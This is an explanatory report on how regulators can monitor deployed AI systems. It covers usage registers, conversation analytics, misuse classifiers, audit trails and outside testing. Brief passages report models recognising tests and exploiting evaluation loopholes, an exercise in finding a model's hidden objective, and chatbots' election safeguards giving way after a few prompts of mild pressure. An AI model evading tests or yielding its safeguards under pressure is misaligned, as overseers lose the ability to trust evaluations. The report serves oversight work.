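# How regulators can monitor AI systems in use, and what open models and public data add

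## What regulators need to see, and where AI systems can be observed

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once it is in real use. It includes usage statistics, test questions from outside, examination of the underlying software and reports of harm. Authorities have long done comparable work on medicines, transport and banks. The practice is still new for AI, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Most of their requests run through machines that private companies own or rent.

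An AI model is a trained network defined by a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. A training process, not an engineer, sets the weights from examples. An AI system is what people use, and it combines a model with instructions, filters, tools and an interface. One model can be part of thousands of systems and behave differently in each. This happens most with general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products.

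### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a recruiter pastes two CVs into a chatbot and asks which applicant to interview. The recruiter's employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that developed the chatbot and put it on the market is its provider. The model inside the chatbot may come from the same company or from another provider.

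The recruiter's text first reaches the product, meaning the website or app and the programs behind it. The product adds material that the recruiter never sees, such as the provider's standing instructions on tone and forbidden subjects, and perhaps some instructions from the employer. A filter, often a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, checks the combined text and may block it. Text that passes goes to the host, the company whose servers run the model. The model writes an answer and may use tools such as web search. Another filter may check the answer before the product displays it, and one or more of the companies store a record. The recruiter then invites one applicant and rejects the other, outside any of these computer systems.

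How much any one company knows depends on how many of these roles it fills. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, where OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and runs the app. With the language-learning product Duolingo Max, Duolingo runs the app and an OpenAI model supplies the answers. Mistral developed the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it for other firms. When different companies fill these roles, the app's provider knows what the product is for. The host handles the traffic, but its customers expect it not to read their data. The model's provider may know very little about the product's purpose or the traffic.

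| Point of observation | What an observer could learn there | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training records | What the model learned from, and how | The model's provider |
| The user's screen | Answers as people receive them, after instructions and filters | The product's provider, through accounts and terms of use; the deployer, for internal systems |
| The API, the interface through which programs send requests | Answers in bulk, sometimes without the consumer product's instructions and filters | The host or the model's provider |
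| The filters | What the system blocked and what it let through | Whoever runs the filter, usually a provider |
| Usage records | What people asked, and what the system answered or did | The product's provider and the host; sometimes the deployer |
| The model's weights and internal activity | How the model arrives at its answers, so far as current methods can tell | The model's provider |
| The world after the answer | Decisions, complaints, losses, injuries | Scattered among deployers, users and the people affected |

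An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, whether through the screen or the API. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Black-box testing might show that the chatbot favours applicants with certain names, but explaining why, and how to remove the preference, usually requires more access. How much more depends on the question the audit has to settle.

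Some providers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. If the training data and training code are also public, the model is fully open. Publishing the weights gives every researcher white-box access, but it also makes use harder to observe, because companies and individuals can run the model on their own hardware, where no large host keeps records. Stein and colleagues point out that hosts would then be small and dispersed, which makes it difficult to collect usage data at scale. Bengio and colleagues add that a provider cannot recall the weights once they are published.

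### Why a check before release is not enough

Governments have put most of their effort into the stage before release, as Stein and colleagues observed in 2024. A provider or a state institute tests a new model, and the results inform the decision to launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that drew on 87 papers and three workshops, explains why this approach misses so much. Real use lacks the controlled conditions of a test. A model can give different answers to the same request. It also works alongside servers, tools and classifiers, each of which can fail or be attacked.

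The system also changes after launch. The employer in the example may connect its chatbot to the applicant database and let it send rejections, a use that nobody tested. Recruiters in another country may start typing in another language. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, describes benchmarks in six languages that showed model performance can be fragile across languages. The provider may also swap in a newer model or add a feature while keeping the product's name. Participants in CAISI's workshops said it was difficult to check new features against their own policies when vendors release them so quickly.

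Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Companies have also used conventional software to treat officials differently from customers. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a Georgetown Law concept paper by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), describes how Uber used analytics to detect and reject ride requests from city transport officials. Testing after release has the same problem, since an inspector's account may look different from a customer's. Records of what real customers received are harder to stage, provided the inspector can verify that they are complete.

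The limited evidence that monitoring in use reduces harm comes mostly from older industries. Stein and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which links population-wide data on a drug to individual doctors' observations and can respond by adding a warning label or, at the extreme, taking the drug off the market. They also cite transport accident investigation, which sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. That exception suggests that monitoring helps where an institution has the means to act on what it finds. Checks before launch are still needed. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that an external audit after launch can delay remedies while harmful effects spread.

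### Six tasks

Anyone overseeing AI in use has six tasks, which follow from the points along the request's path. These tasks also serve as a checklist for judging a method or a law.

1. Know what is deployed: which systems are in use, on which models, in which sectors. Hosts hold much of this. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask them for the size of the user base and for volumes of requests by industry and region. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes official registers of models as a more mature starting point than direct government monitoring, for which it found no robust national standards.

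2. See how it is used. The same chatbot can screen CVs, draft letters or stand in for a therapist, and the risks differ accordingly. The evidence lies in usage records, meaning logs of requests and answers or statistics drawn from them. Users may have typed personal details into those logs, and companies regard the statistics as commercially sensitive.

3. Test its behaviour. An auditor sends chosen inputs and compares the outputs, for example the same CV under two names. This needs the least cooperation from the company, though the company can still close the account.

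4. Inspect the model. With white-box access an auditor can look for abilities or tendencies that ordinary questions fail to bring out.

5. Trace the training data. The data can help to explain a bias, reveal copied or private material, or show that a model had already seen the test questions. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective; the team without access to the training data failed.

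6. Learn of incidents and investigate them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its permitted bounds. Reports can come from companies, users, the press or the people harmed, and an investigator then needs the records to reconstruct what happened.

The tasks depend on one another. Fifty complaints about a CV screening tool suggest a much higher risk if employers ran it a thousand times than if they ran it ten million times, so regulators can learn little about risk from incident counts without usage figures. Stein and colleagues call linking such sources "interconnected monitoring", and they want governments to organise it because no company in the chain has all the data. A regulator could start with a few figures, find out which are informative, and ask better questions the next time.

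### Who does the work now

Much of the work takes the form of audits, which are structured checks of a system against a stated question or standard. The company itself usually carries out the first one. Its internal teams can see the code, data and test results, and can fix faults before launch. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because firms conduct them so differently and rarely share the results.

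Hired auditors are meant to provide the missing independence. In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires third-party bias audits of automated CV-screening software. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, finds the required statistics too weak for their purpose. A company can comply by reporting the percentage of candidates in each race and gender category that its algorithm selected. Nothing indicates that the audit controlled for other differences, such as education, so the figures cannot show whether the software treats similar candidates alike. Critics also complain that the law's definition of a screening system lets some employers avoid the audit.

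Auditors also have a financial reason to go easy on a company if they answer to its management. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators assign auditors at random and pay them from fees collected from the companies. State institutes avoid this conflict. Those in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, and Stein and colleagues propose extending these agreements to data from after release. But voluntary access depends on the companies' goodwill, and those that share the most may not be the ones that most need monitoring.

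Academic researchers, civil society groups and journalists do much of the rest of the monitoring, often with public information alone. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, audited COMPAS, a tool the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Outsiders like these can choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they cannot compel anyone to answer.

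### The tools and powers that are missing

These auditors have many tools for scoring a model. The most detailed count comes from a survey that *Technical AI Governance in Practice* revisits. The survey combined interviews with 35 audit practitioners with a catalogue of tools, 390 in its first version and 435 in the revised one. Of the 435, 194 help to set or manage standards (such as checklists and statements of principle) and 126 measure performance. Another 43 help to collect data about systems in operation, and 13 give auditors some access to a company's own models or data. A further 43 help to discover harms, many of them by gathering incident reports. Only 14 support action on the findings, such as organising or legal research, and 2 help to communicate them.

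The count doesn't measure quality, and the catalogue covers only publicly listed tools, so it omits software that companies keep private. The interviews suggest the same pattern, though. Practitioners told the researchers that they struggled to get good data about how systems behave, and external auditors may not even know where AI is in use. Of the tasks on the checklist, many tools exist for testing behaviour, but few for finding out what is deployed or following up incidents.

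Better software would not solve the access problem, because a regulator also needs the authority to demand information. Cohen and colleagues drew up their list of missing powers for US federal agencies, partly through workshops with academics and regulators. Some agencies already hold some of these powers, but coverage is uneven. The authors want every agency that oversees digital businesses to be able to:

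- inspect premises, require regular reports and audits, and make companies create and keep records, all without first opening an investigation;
- put follow-up questions, and order a company to produce information it does not yet have, if necessary by running an experiment on its own product;
- test systems with full access from inside the company, under a rule that forbids the company to evade or distort the tests;
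- choose the form of oversight to suit the sector, with continuous on-site supervision for the most important platforms;
- set standards for audits and for the design of systems, so that others can verify compliance;
- enforce these duties with fines that grow with company size, penalties for some executives and, in severe cases, orders to reorganise the company.

The paper also proposes a central board to lend expertise to other agencies, a research institute to arrange access for academics and journalists, and a body to oversee the auditors. It does not test whether agencies with these powers detect more harm. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes a similar diagnosis from Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution. He said that in 2023 many agencies lacked the authority to make firms retain data, code and models, the authority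 to subpoena those materials, the technical ability to audit, and the legal authority to set rules.

The burdens of more access can outweigh its benefits. Cohen and colleagues place full reproducibility at the top of their scale, meaning a snapshot of data, code and operating environment complete enough to repeat a model's training or its exact outputs. For large systems, this could take a lot of storage, labour and computing, and some of the necessary techniques do not exist yet. They would therefore reserve it for cases such as voting machines and power grids, or for companies that have already cheated an inspector. They also want strict legal barriers between monitoring data and unrelated criminal, immigration or national security investigations. The chatbot's records contain the applicants' CVs as well as evidence of the provider's mistakes, so a regulator that collects them takes on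 a duty to protect both applicants.

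## Finding out which systems are in use and how people use them

A government can order its own departments to list the AI they use, so the public sector should be the easiest place to start. Many governments now publish such lists, usually called registers or inventories. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted their contents into 23 fields. Every register had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the US and Dutch registers had a field for risks, and only the US register had one for how a person could appeal.

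### Registers of government AI

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool and their reasons for using it. The government published it in November 2021, but few bodies filled it in until it became mandatory for central departments in 2024. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, six from the standard's first two and a half years and 53 from the following twelve months. By October 2023, the legal charity Public Law Project had listed 55 government tools in its own register, *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). Das and Guha found 133 official records in the summer of 2026.

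Those 133 records are not a full count. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the duty covers only tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that deal directly with the public. A chatbot that officials use to draft internal notes could easily fall outside it. Departments met a target to publish their records by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools identified by March of that year and left out the departments' associated public bodies, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The same page calls the result "a full picture". Two months later a minister, Ian Murray, said in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that no single mandatory mechanism counts every tool in operation.

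Murray also explained that the government enforces the standard, which is policy and not law, by withholding money for a tool within its scope until the team promises to publish a record. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) nevertheless finds that failure to register a tool neither prevents its use nor triggers any formal consequence. The spending rule gives central government some leverage over new purchases, but it probably does little about tools that departments already own or AI features added in updates to existing software.

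The US federal inventory is much larger. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started to include research projects, without any major change in how much AI it used. The total omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. It also includes retired systems, and where agencies gave the stage, nearly 60% of uses were pilots or had not reached deployment.

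The most widely used products get the least detailed entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form because listing every use would be impractical. According to FedScoop, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. One entry can therefore cover thousands of employees who use the same chatbot for very different work.

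Agencies have to supply more information about "high-impact" uses, including how they tested the system and how people can appeal. Brookings found 445 such uses, and agencies had not supplied all the required information for more than 85% of those already deployed. The label applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, often because they judged that the AI output was not the principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she considers the definition extremely narrow. If software ranks benefit claims and an official makes the decision, an agency can argue the ranking is not the principal basis, even if the official nearly always follows it.

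The Dutch register comes closer to a list of systems in use, since 91% of its 1,507 records describe systems in operation. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Oversight authorities told her that the entries were of limited use to them. She did find a benefit inside the agencies, because officials who fill in the form have to ask whether the system is justified and what its legal basis is. The paper also cites research on the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which listed uncontroversial municipal tools but left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

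A regulator can test a register's completeness by comparing it with a second list for the same country. Das and Guha compared official registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government AI projects. For the UK, the collection had 135 records and the official register had 133, but the researchers could match only six. They matched nine of the collection's 168 records for the Netherlands and 48 of 65 for Norway, which had the best match. The true overlap may be higher, since the two kinds of list define a system differently and the researchers accepted only clear matches. But anyone who relied on just one of the UK lists would probably miss many systems. Purchase records and outside lists like the Public Law Project's are inexpensive ways to look for systems missing from a register.

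### What companies disclose

Most private firms have no register in which to record their use of AI, although the European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Surveys can provide some of the missing information. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Stein and colleagues think a survey may be good enough for rough figures such as the number of users. But respondents can report only what they know, and a manager may not know that staff paste CVs into a free chatbot.

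Model developers have better figures but publish few of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though part of that fall may reflect harder indicators, since 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Developers earned on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which includes the products that rely on a model and its largest government contracts. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI earned nothing for usage data. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

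Even a high score does not always mean that the public can see how people use a model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received full marks for usage data, and IBM received 80%. Both disclosed that they lack information on how much their customers use the models and for what. The Index generally gives a point to a developer that admits such a gap and names the party it depends on for the information. That is a sensible way to score honesty, and a regulator can learn from the disclosure whom to ask next, but the usage figures are still missing.

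### Turning conversations into statistics

Usage records could supply those figures. Besides the request and the answer, a typical record holds the time, the account and the model version, and often notes whether a filter intervened. Nobody could read millions of these, and reading them would expose what people had typed in confidence. Companies have therefore developed methods that let software read the conversations and show analysts only totals. Suppose the records include a recruiter's request to compare two CVs. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

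1. Strip identities. Software removes names, addresses and account numbers. This offers limited protection, because a list of past employers and dates can be enough to identify an applicant.
2. Summarise. A model reads the conversation and writes a short description, such as "compares two candidates for an office job", under instructions to omit personal details.
3. Cluster. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together. A model then gives each group a title, such as "screening job applicants".
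4. Suppress small groups. The software discards every group with fewer than a set number of conversations or accounts, since a very small group could point to a particular person or firm.
5. Publish totals. The company reports what share of conversations each remaining group makes up, perhaps by language or country.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's tool of the same name to analyze one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the chatbot Claude. Developing web and mobile applications was the most common use, at a little over 10% of conversations. To check the method, the researchers ran it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also detected a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that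 judged conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's researchers chose the categories in advance and had a model assign messages to them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That share comes to some 340 million messages a week, a count that would be more useful to a health authority than the percentage.

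### When the company picks the categories

The two companies' results differ on programming. It accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas Anthropic's researchers assigned 37% of Claude conversations to computing and mathematical work in a 2025 study of economic tasks. Programmers may well favour Claude, and the studies also used different categories and units, with one counting messages and the other conversations. An outsider with only the published totals cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the users and how much from the method.

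The same difficulty affects questions that matter more to regulators. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to an estranged sister. The company can count that as writing or as personal reflection, and its figure for emotional use depends on the choice. An employment regulator would want to know how often people use a chatbot to decide who gets a job, but the company may count a recruiter's request under a broad category such as business or practical guidance. If a use has no category of its own, the regulator cannot tell from the totals whether it is rare or counted under another category.

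A regulator also cannot tell from the totals whom the company left out. OpenAI's study covered only consumer accounts, so it did not include companies' use of ChatGPT under business contracts. It also excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. These are reasonable ways to protect privacy, but they remove some of the people a regulator may worry about most. Withholding results for small groups can also hide a rare and dangerous use, because it may never reach the minimum size.

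A regulator could address some of these problems without anyone reading private chats. It could ask for the written instructions that define each category, or supply its own categories and have the company run the analysis again. It could also insert artificial conversations whose correct category it knows and check how the software classifies them. Finally, it could compare the results with public collections of conversations, though the users in those collections are unlikely to be typical.

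### Searching for rare misuse

Totals describe common uses well. To find individual cases of misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software, companies use classifiers, programs that label each conversation as suspicious or not. A classifier can have high overall accuracy even when nearly everything it flags is harmless.

Take one million conversations, of which one in 10,000 involves misuse. That makes 100 cases. The classifier catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations:

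| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary use | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. If a company reported its flags as cases of misuse, it would overstate the problem a hundredfold. If it closed every flagged account, it would punish about a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. And if a person spent one minute on each flag, reviewing them would take 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, for every million conversations.

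A regulator could correct the total by subtracting the expected false alarms, but only if it knew the false alarm rate almost exactly. With a true detection rate *t*, a false alarm rate *f*, *N* conversations and *F* flags, the estimated number of cases is (*F* − *fN*) / (*t* − *f*). Here that gives (10,094 − 10,000) / 0.94 = 100, which is correct. If the real false alarm rate were 1.01% and the company believed it was 1%, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point, the formula would give about 206 cases, roughly double the true number.

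Checking the flagged conversations with a second classifier can help considerably. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 true cases and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, two classifiers often make mistakes on the same material. Using Clio, Anthropic's researchers found that the company's filters had wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about networks and security, as well as the combat statistics of fantasy games. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of human review on two random samples, one of flagged conversations and one of the rest. The first sample shows how many flags are correct. The second gives some idea of what the classifier misses, but it has to be very large to contain any rare cases.

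### Logs and identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision. Its conversations may record only part of what it does. If a recruiter tells an agent connected to the applicant database to clear the backlog, the conversation may contain only that instruction and a reply that the work is done. A log of the agent's actions would also show which applications it opened and which people it rejected.

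Stein and colleagues want governments to support standards for such logs and for identifiers that agents display when they deal with others. People could use an identifier to see that they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it. A rejected applicant could quote the identifier in a complaint, and the regulator could use it to find the right log. This works for firms that follow the standard, but a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can leave the identifier off.

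An investigator also needs to know how the company had set up the system at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank must establish which version of the model was answering customers, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many real organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

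Their proposed audit trail records technical changes and human approvals together in chronological order and makes later alterations detectable. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the codes that follow. The researchers also wrote a software library to show that companies could add such a trail to existing systems with little effort. Their scenarios are invented, so they don't show that investigators would reach better answers. Protection against tampering also can't reveal an event the company never recorded. A regulator could look for such omissions by comparing the trail with records held elsewhere, such as the host's bills or the emails applicants received.

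### Joining the records

Comparisons of that kind are central to the interconnected monitoring that Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024. They want governments to link three groups of information: which applications and industries use a model, what people do with each application, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Among the figures that they suggest governments request are these:

| Figure | What it could help to show | Drawback |
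|---|---|---|
| Intended use of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses need attention first | Competitors could learn about gaps in the market |
| How much applications use tools, such as web access | How far systems can act on their own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Over-reliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample of people who agree to share |
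| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |
| Minutes of downtime per month | The harm from outages as reliance grows | Customers already press providers to avoid outages |

Regulators can combine these figures to answer questions that no single source could. Hosts' data might show that many employers depend on one model, and application data might show that they use it to screen CVs. If complaints then suggest that the model disfavours certain names, the regulator knows that the same applicants may be losing out at many firms at once. Without the combined data, each employer would look like a separate case.

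The records can be linked only if they have something in common. If the host logs a model version, the application provider logs a product name and the applicant records only the employer's name, nobody can match them with confidence. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers that each company in the chain can record, which would help. Even good links would not prove that screening software causes complaints, because employers that buy it probably receive more applications than others and so would attract more complaints anyway.

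The proposal rests on analogies with other industries and calls for future work to assess which monitoring methods are effective. Data collection has a precedent in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Firms may be more willing to report accurately to a statistical office because it has no role in punishing them.

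### Counting AI output where it arrives

Regulators can also measure AI use on the platforms where its output appears, without help from the companies that provide the models. The music streaming service Deezer, for example, runs detection software on uploaded tracks. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer (2026) reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1–3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. These listening figures suggest that much of the music is uploaded to collect royalties from fake plays, whereas the upload figures alone might give the impression that AI music was replacing human musicians.

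False alarms matter far less here than in the search for rare misuse, because there is much more to find. If AI made half of 180,000 daily uploads, a detector like the one in the earlier example, which catches 95% with 1% false alarms, would flag 85,500 AI tracks and 900 human ones. About 99% of its flags would be right.

Courts, universities and job portals could count AI-written submissions in the same way, though text may be harder to recognise than music. Such counts show how much AI-generated material reaches one place and how that amount changes, but usually not which system produced it or what the user asked for. Their accuracy also depends on the detector keeping up with new models. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments encourage watermarks, which are hidden signals that a provider builds into a model's output, and other records of where content came from. Both would make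 the counts more reliable, at least for material from providers that cooperate.

### Who may read the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, politics and marriages, and few expect an official to read these conversations. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that government scanning of them would limit political freedom, especially as politics in some countries becomes more authoritarian. They compare the extreme version of such scanning with proposals to scan private WhatsApp messages on users' phones, which drew strong criticism. In the misuse example, a reviewer who opened every flagged conversation would read 9,999 innocent ones to find 95 that deserved attention.

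One reply is that regulators mostly need totals. Totals answer many questions about how people use AI, and leaving out figures for small groups makes it hard to trace a number back to one person, but these measures protect groups less well. A hostile government could still use a table of topics by district to find where people ask about asylum or abortion.

Sampling exposes fewer people's conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations is enough to estimate the share of any common use to within about 0.3 percentage points, no matter how many conversations the company holds. A regulator therefore doesn't need all the logs to estimate how often people ask for medical advice. But if a type of misuse occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, the same sample would contain only about ten cases.

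Secure rooms protect data more strongly. They are controlled computing environments in which analysts run approved calculations and take away only the results. OpenAI's researchers used one to compare ChatGPT use with the occupations of about 130,000 users, and could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. A secure room guards against leaks and curious staff, but not against a government that approves improper questions, so an independent body would have to decide which analyses may run and publish a list of them.

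Stein and Dunlop also mention restricting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would cover an employer's screening of CVs but not private conversations. The case for inspecting individual records is much stronger for CV screening, because the applicants never chose to deal with the system. But the restriction would also exclude people who confide in a consumer chatbot during a crisis. For them, it seems a reasonable compromise to give regulators sampled totals from a secure room and let them open individual logs only when a specific complaint or injury justifies it.

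## Testing a deployed system from outside

An outside tester sends questions to the system, as any customer could, and records the answers, or collects output that users have already made public. Neither method depends on what the company agrees to disclose, and a newspaper or a small agency can afford this kind of testing. But testers see at most a small share of what the system produces, and often only the answers to their own questions, while the provider may hold the answers that millions of people received.

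### From a question to an error rate

A test starts with a question narrow enough to answer by measurement. "How often does this chatbot give a wrong registration deadline to someone who asks in English?" specifies what to ask and what counts as a failure, whereas "Is this chatbot safe for voters?" is too vague. Testers should write down the question and the grading rules before they collect any answers, so that they can't later pick whichever definition of failure produces the most striking figure.

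Testers then choose between the consumer product and the API. The API is easier to automate, but it may lack the product's standing instructions, filters and web search. Proof News got different answers from the same Claude model through the API and the chatbot, and Anthropic and Meta had told the outlet that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs. Anyone studying what ordinary users see should therefore test the product, or at least run a few hundred prompts through both and publish the differences. The API is better for studying what other companies receive when they build on the model.

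The prompts should resemble what people type. Providers' logs would be the best source, but outsiders rarely have them, so testers use search-engine suggestions or questions that people have sent to helplines. The sample should also cover the places where users live. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county. A test confined to a few big cities would have shown little about the answers rural voters get. In 48% of the more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in.

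Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the right deadline on one try and a wrong one on another. Testers therefore repeat each prompt in a new conversation and save the full answer with the date, the settings and the exact wording of the prompt.

Graders then compare the answers with a key, such as the deadlines that state election offices publish. How they define a flawed answer can change the result a great deal. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of answers to its general English prompts as flawed. Of all answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, so 29%, 12% or 6% could each be a fair headline figure. The range was even wider in a test by Forum AI, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 36%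 of the election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the graders also counted bias and poor choice of sources. A regulator should ask for the breakdown before reacting to the total.

### Test accounts, paired inputs, volunteers and public posts

With a scripted test account, a tester poses as a particular kind of user. The tester sets the account's language, location and stated interests, then follows the same script on every system. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) recounts a simple version that the US broadcaster NPR ran before the November 2026 midterm elections. NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots for advice on candidates. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", all but Gemini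 gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent.

OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is true, so a script like this can show that a safeguard fails under mild pressure, but not how often that happens to real voters.

In a paired test, the tester sends two inputs that differ in one trait, such as the same CV under two names, and compares the outcomes. The tester can see whether the name changes the answer without having to judge who deserves an interview. The method also works for politics. PBS reported that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, put seven questions about political criticism to ten models, asking about both restrictive and permissive governments. According to the newsletter Anchor Change,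 Anthropic has published a test for political bias built from thousands of paired prompts on opposing positions. Anyone can rerun a public test, but a provider can also tune its model to do well on it, so a regulator would be wise to keep some pairs secret.

Volunteers can supply the real histories and questions that scripted accounts lack. They install a browser extension that copies what a website shows them and sends it to researchers. New York University's Ad Observatory used one to collect the political adverts that Facebook showed its volunteers. The method also suits chatbots, but volunteers are rarely typical users, and a browser extension can't record what happens in a phone app. Strict privacy rules are also needed, since the extension may copy messages from people who never agreed to take part.

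Some systems post their output publicly, so researchers can collect real requests and answers in bulk. What they can conclude depends on how they select the posts. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and found that 72% concerned images of women. This figure describes the targets of abuse, but the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all requests were abusive, because it contained only abusive ones.

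### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers needed to measure an error rate is *n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / *d*)², where *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 14% and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives 0.14 × 0.86 × 98², or about 1,160 answers. Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed.

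| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a 14% error rate to within 2 points | About 1,160 |
| Measure it to within 1 point | About 4,630 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% | About 610 before and 610 after |
| Be 95% likely to see a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers | About 3,000 |
| Be 95% likely to see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers | About 300,000 |

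These figures apply to one system. A tester who wants separate error rates for seven chatbots needs about 1,160 answers from each, or some 8,100 in all.

They also hold only if the answers are independent, and answers to a repeated prompt are not, because a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong once will often get it wrong again. If a tester asks 116 questions ten times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 1,160 answers provide only as much information as about 210 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2 points to nearly 5. Adding questions usually reduces the margin more than adding repeats.

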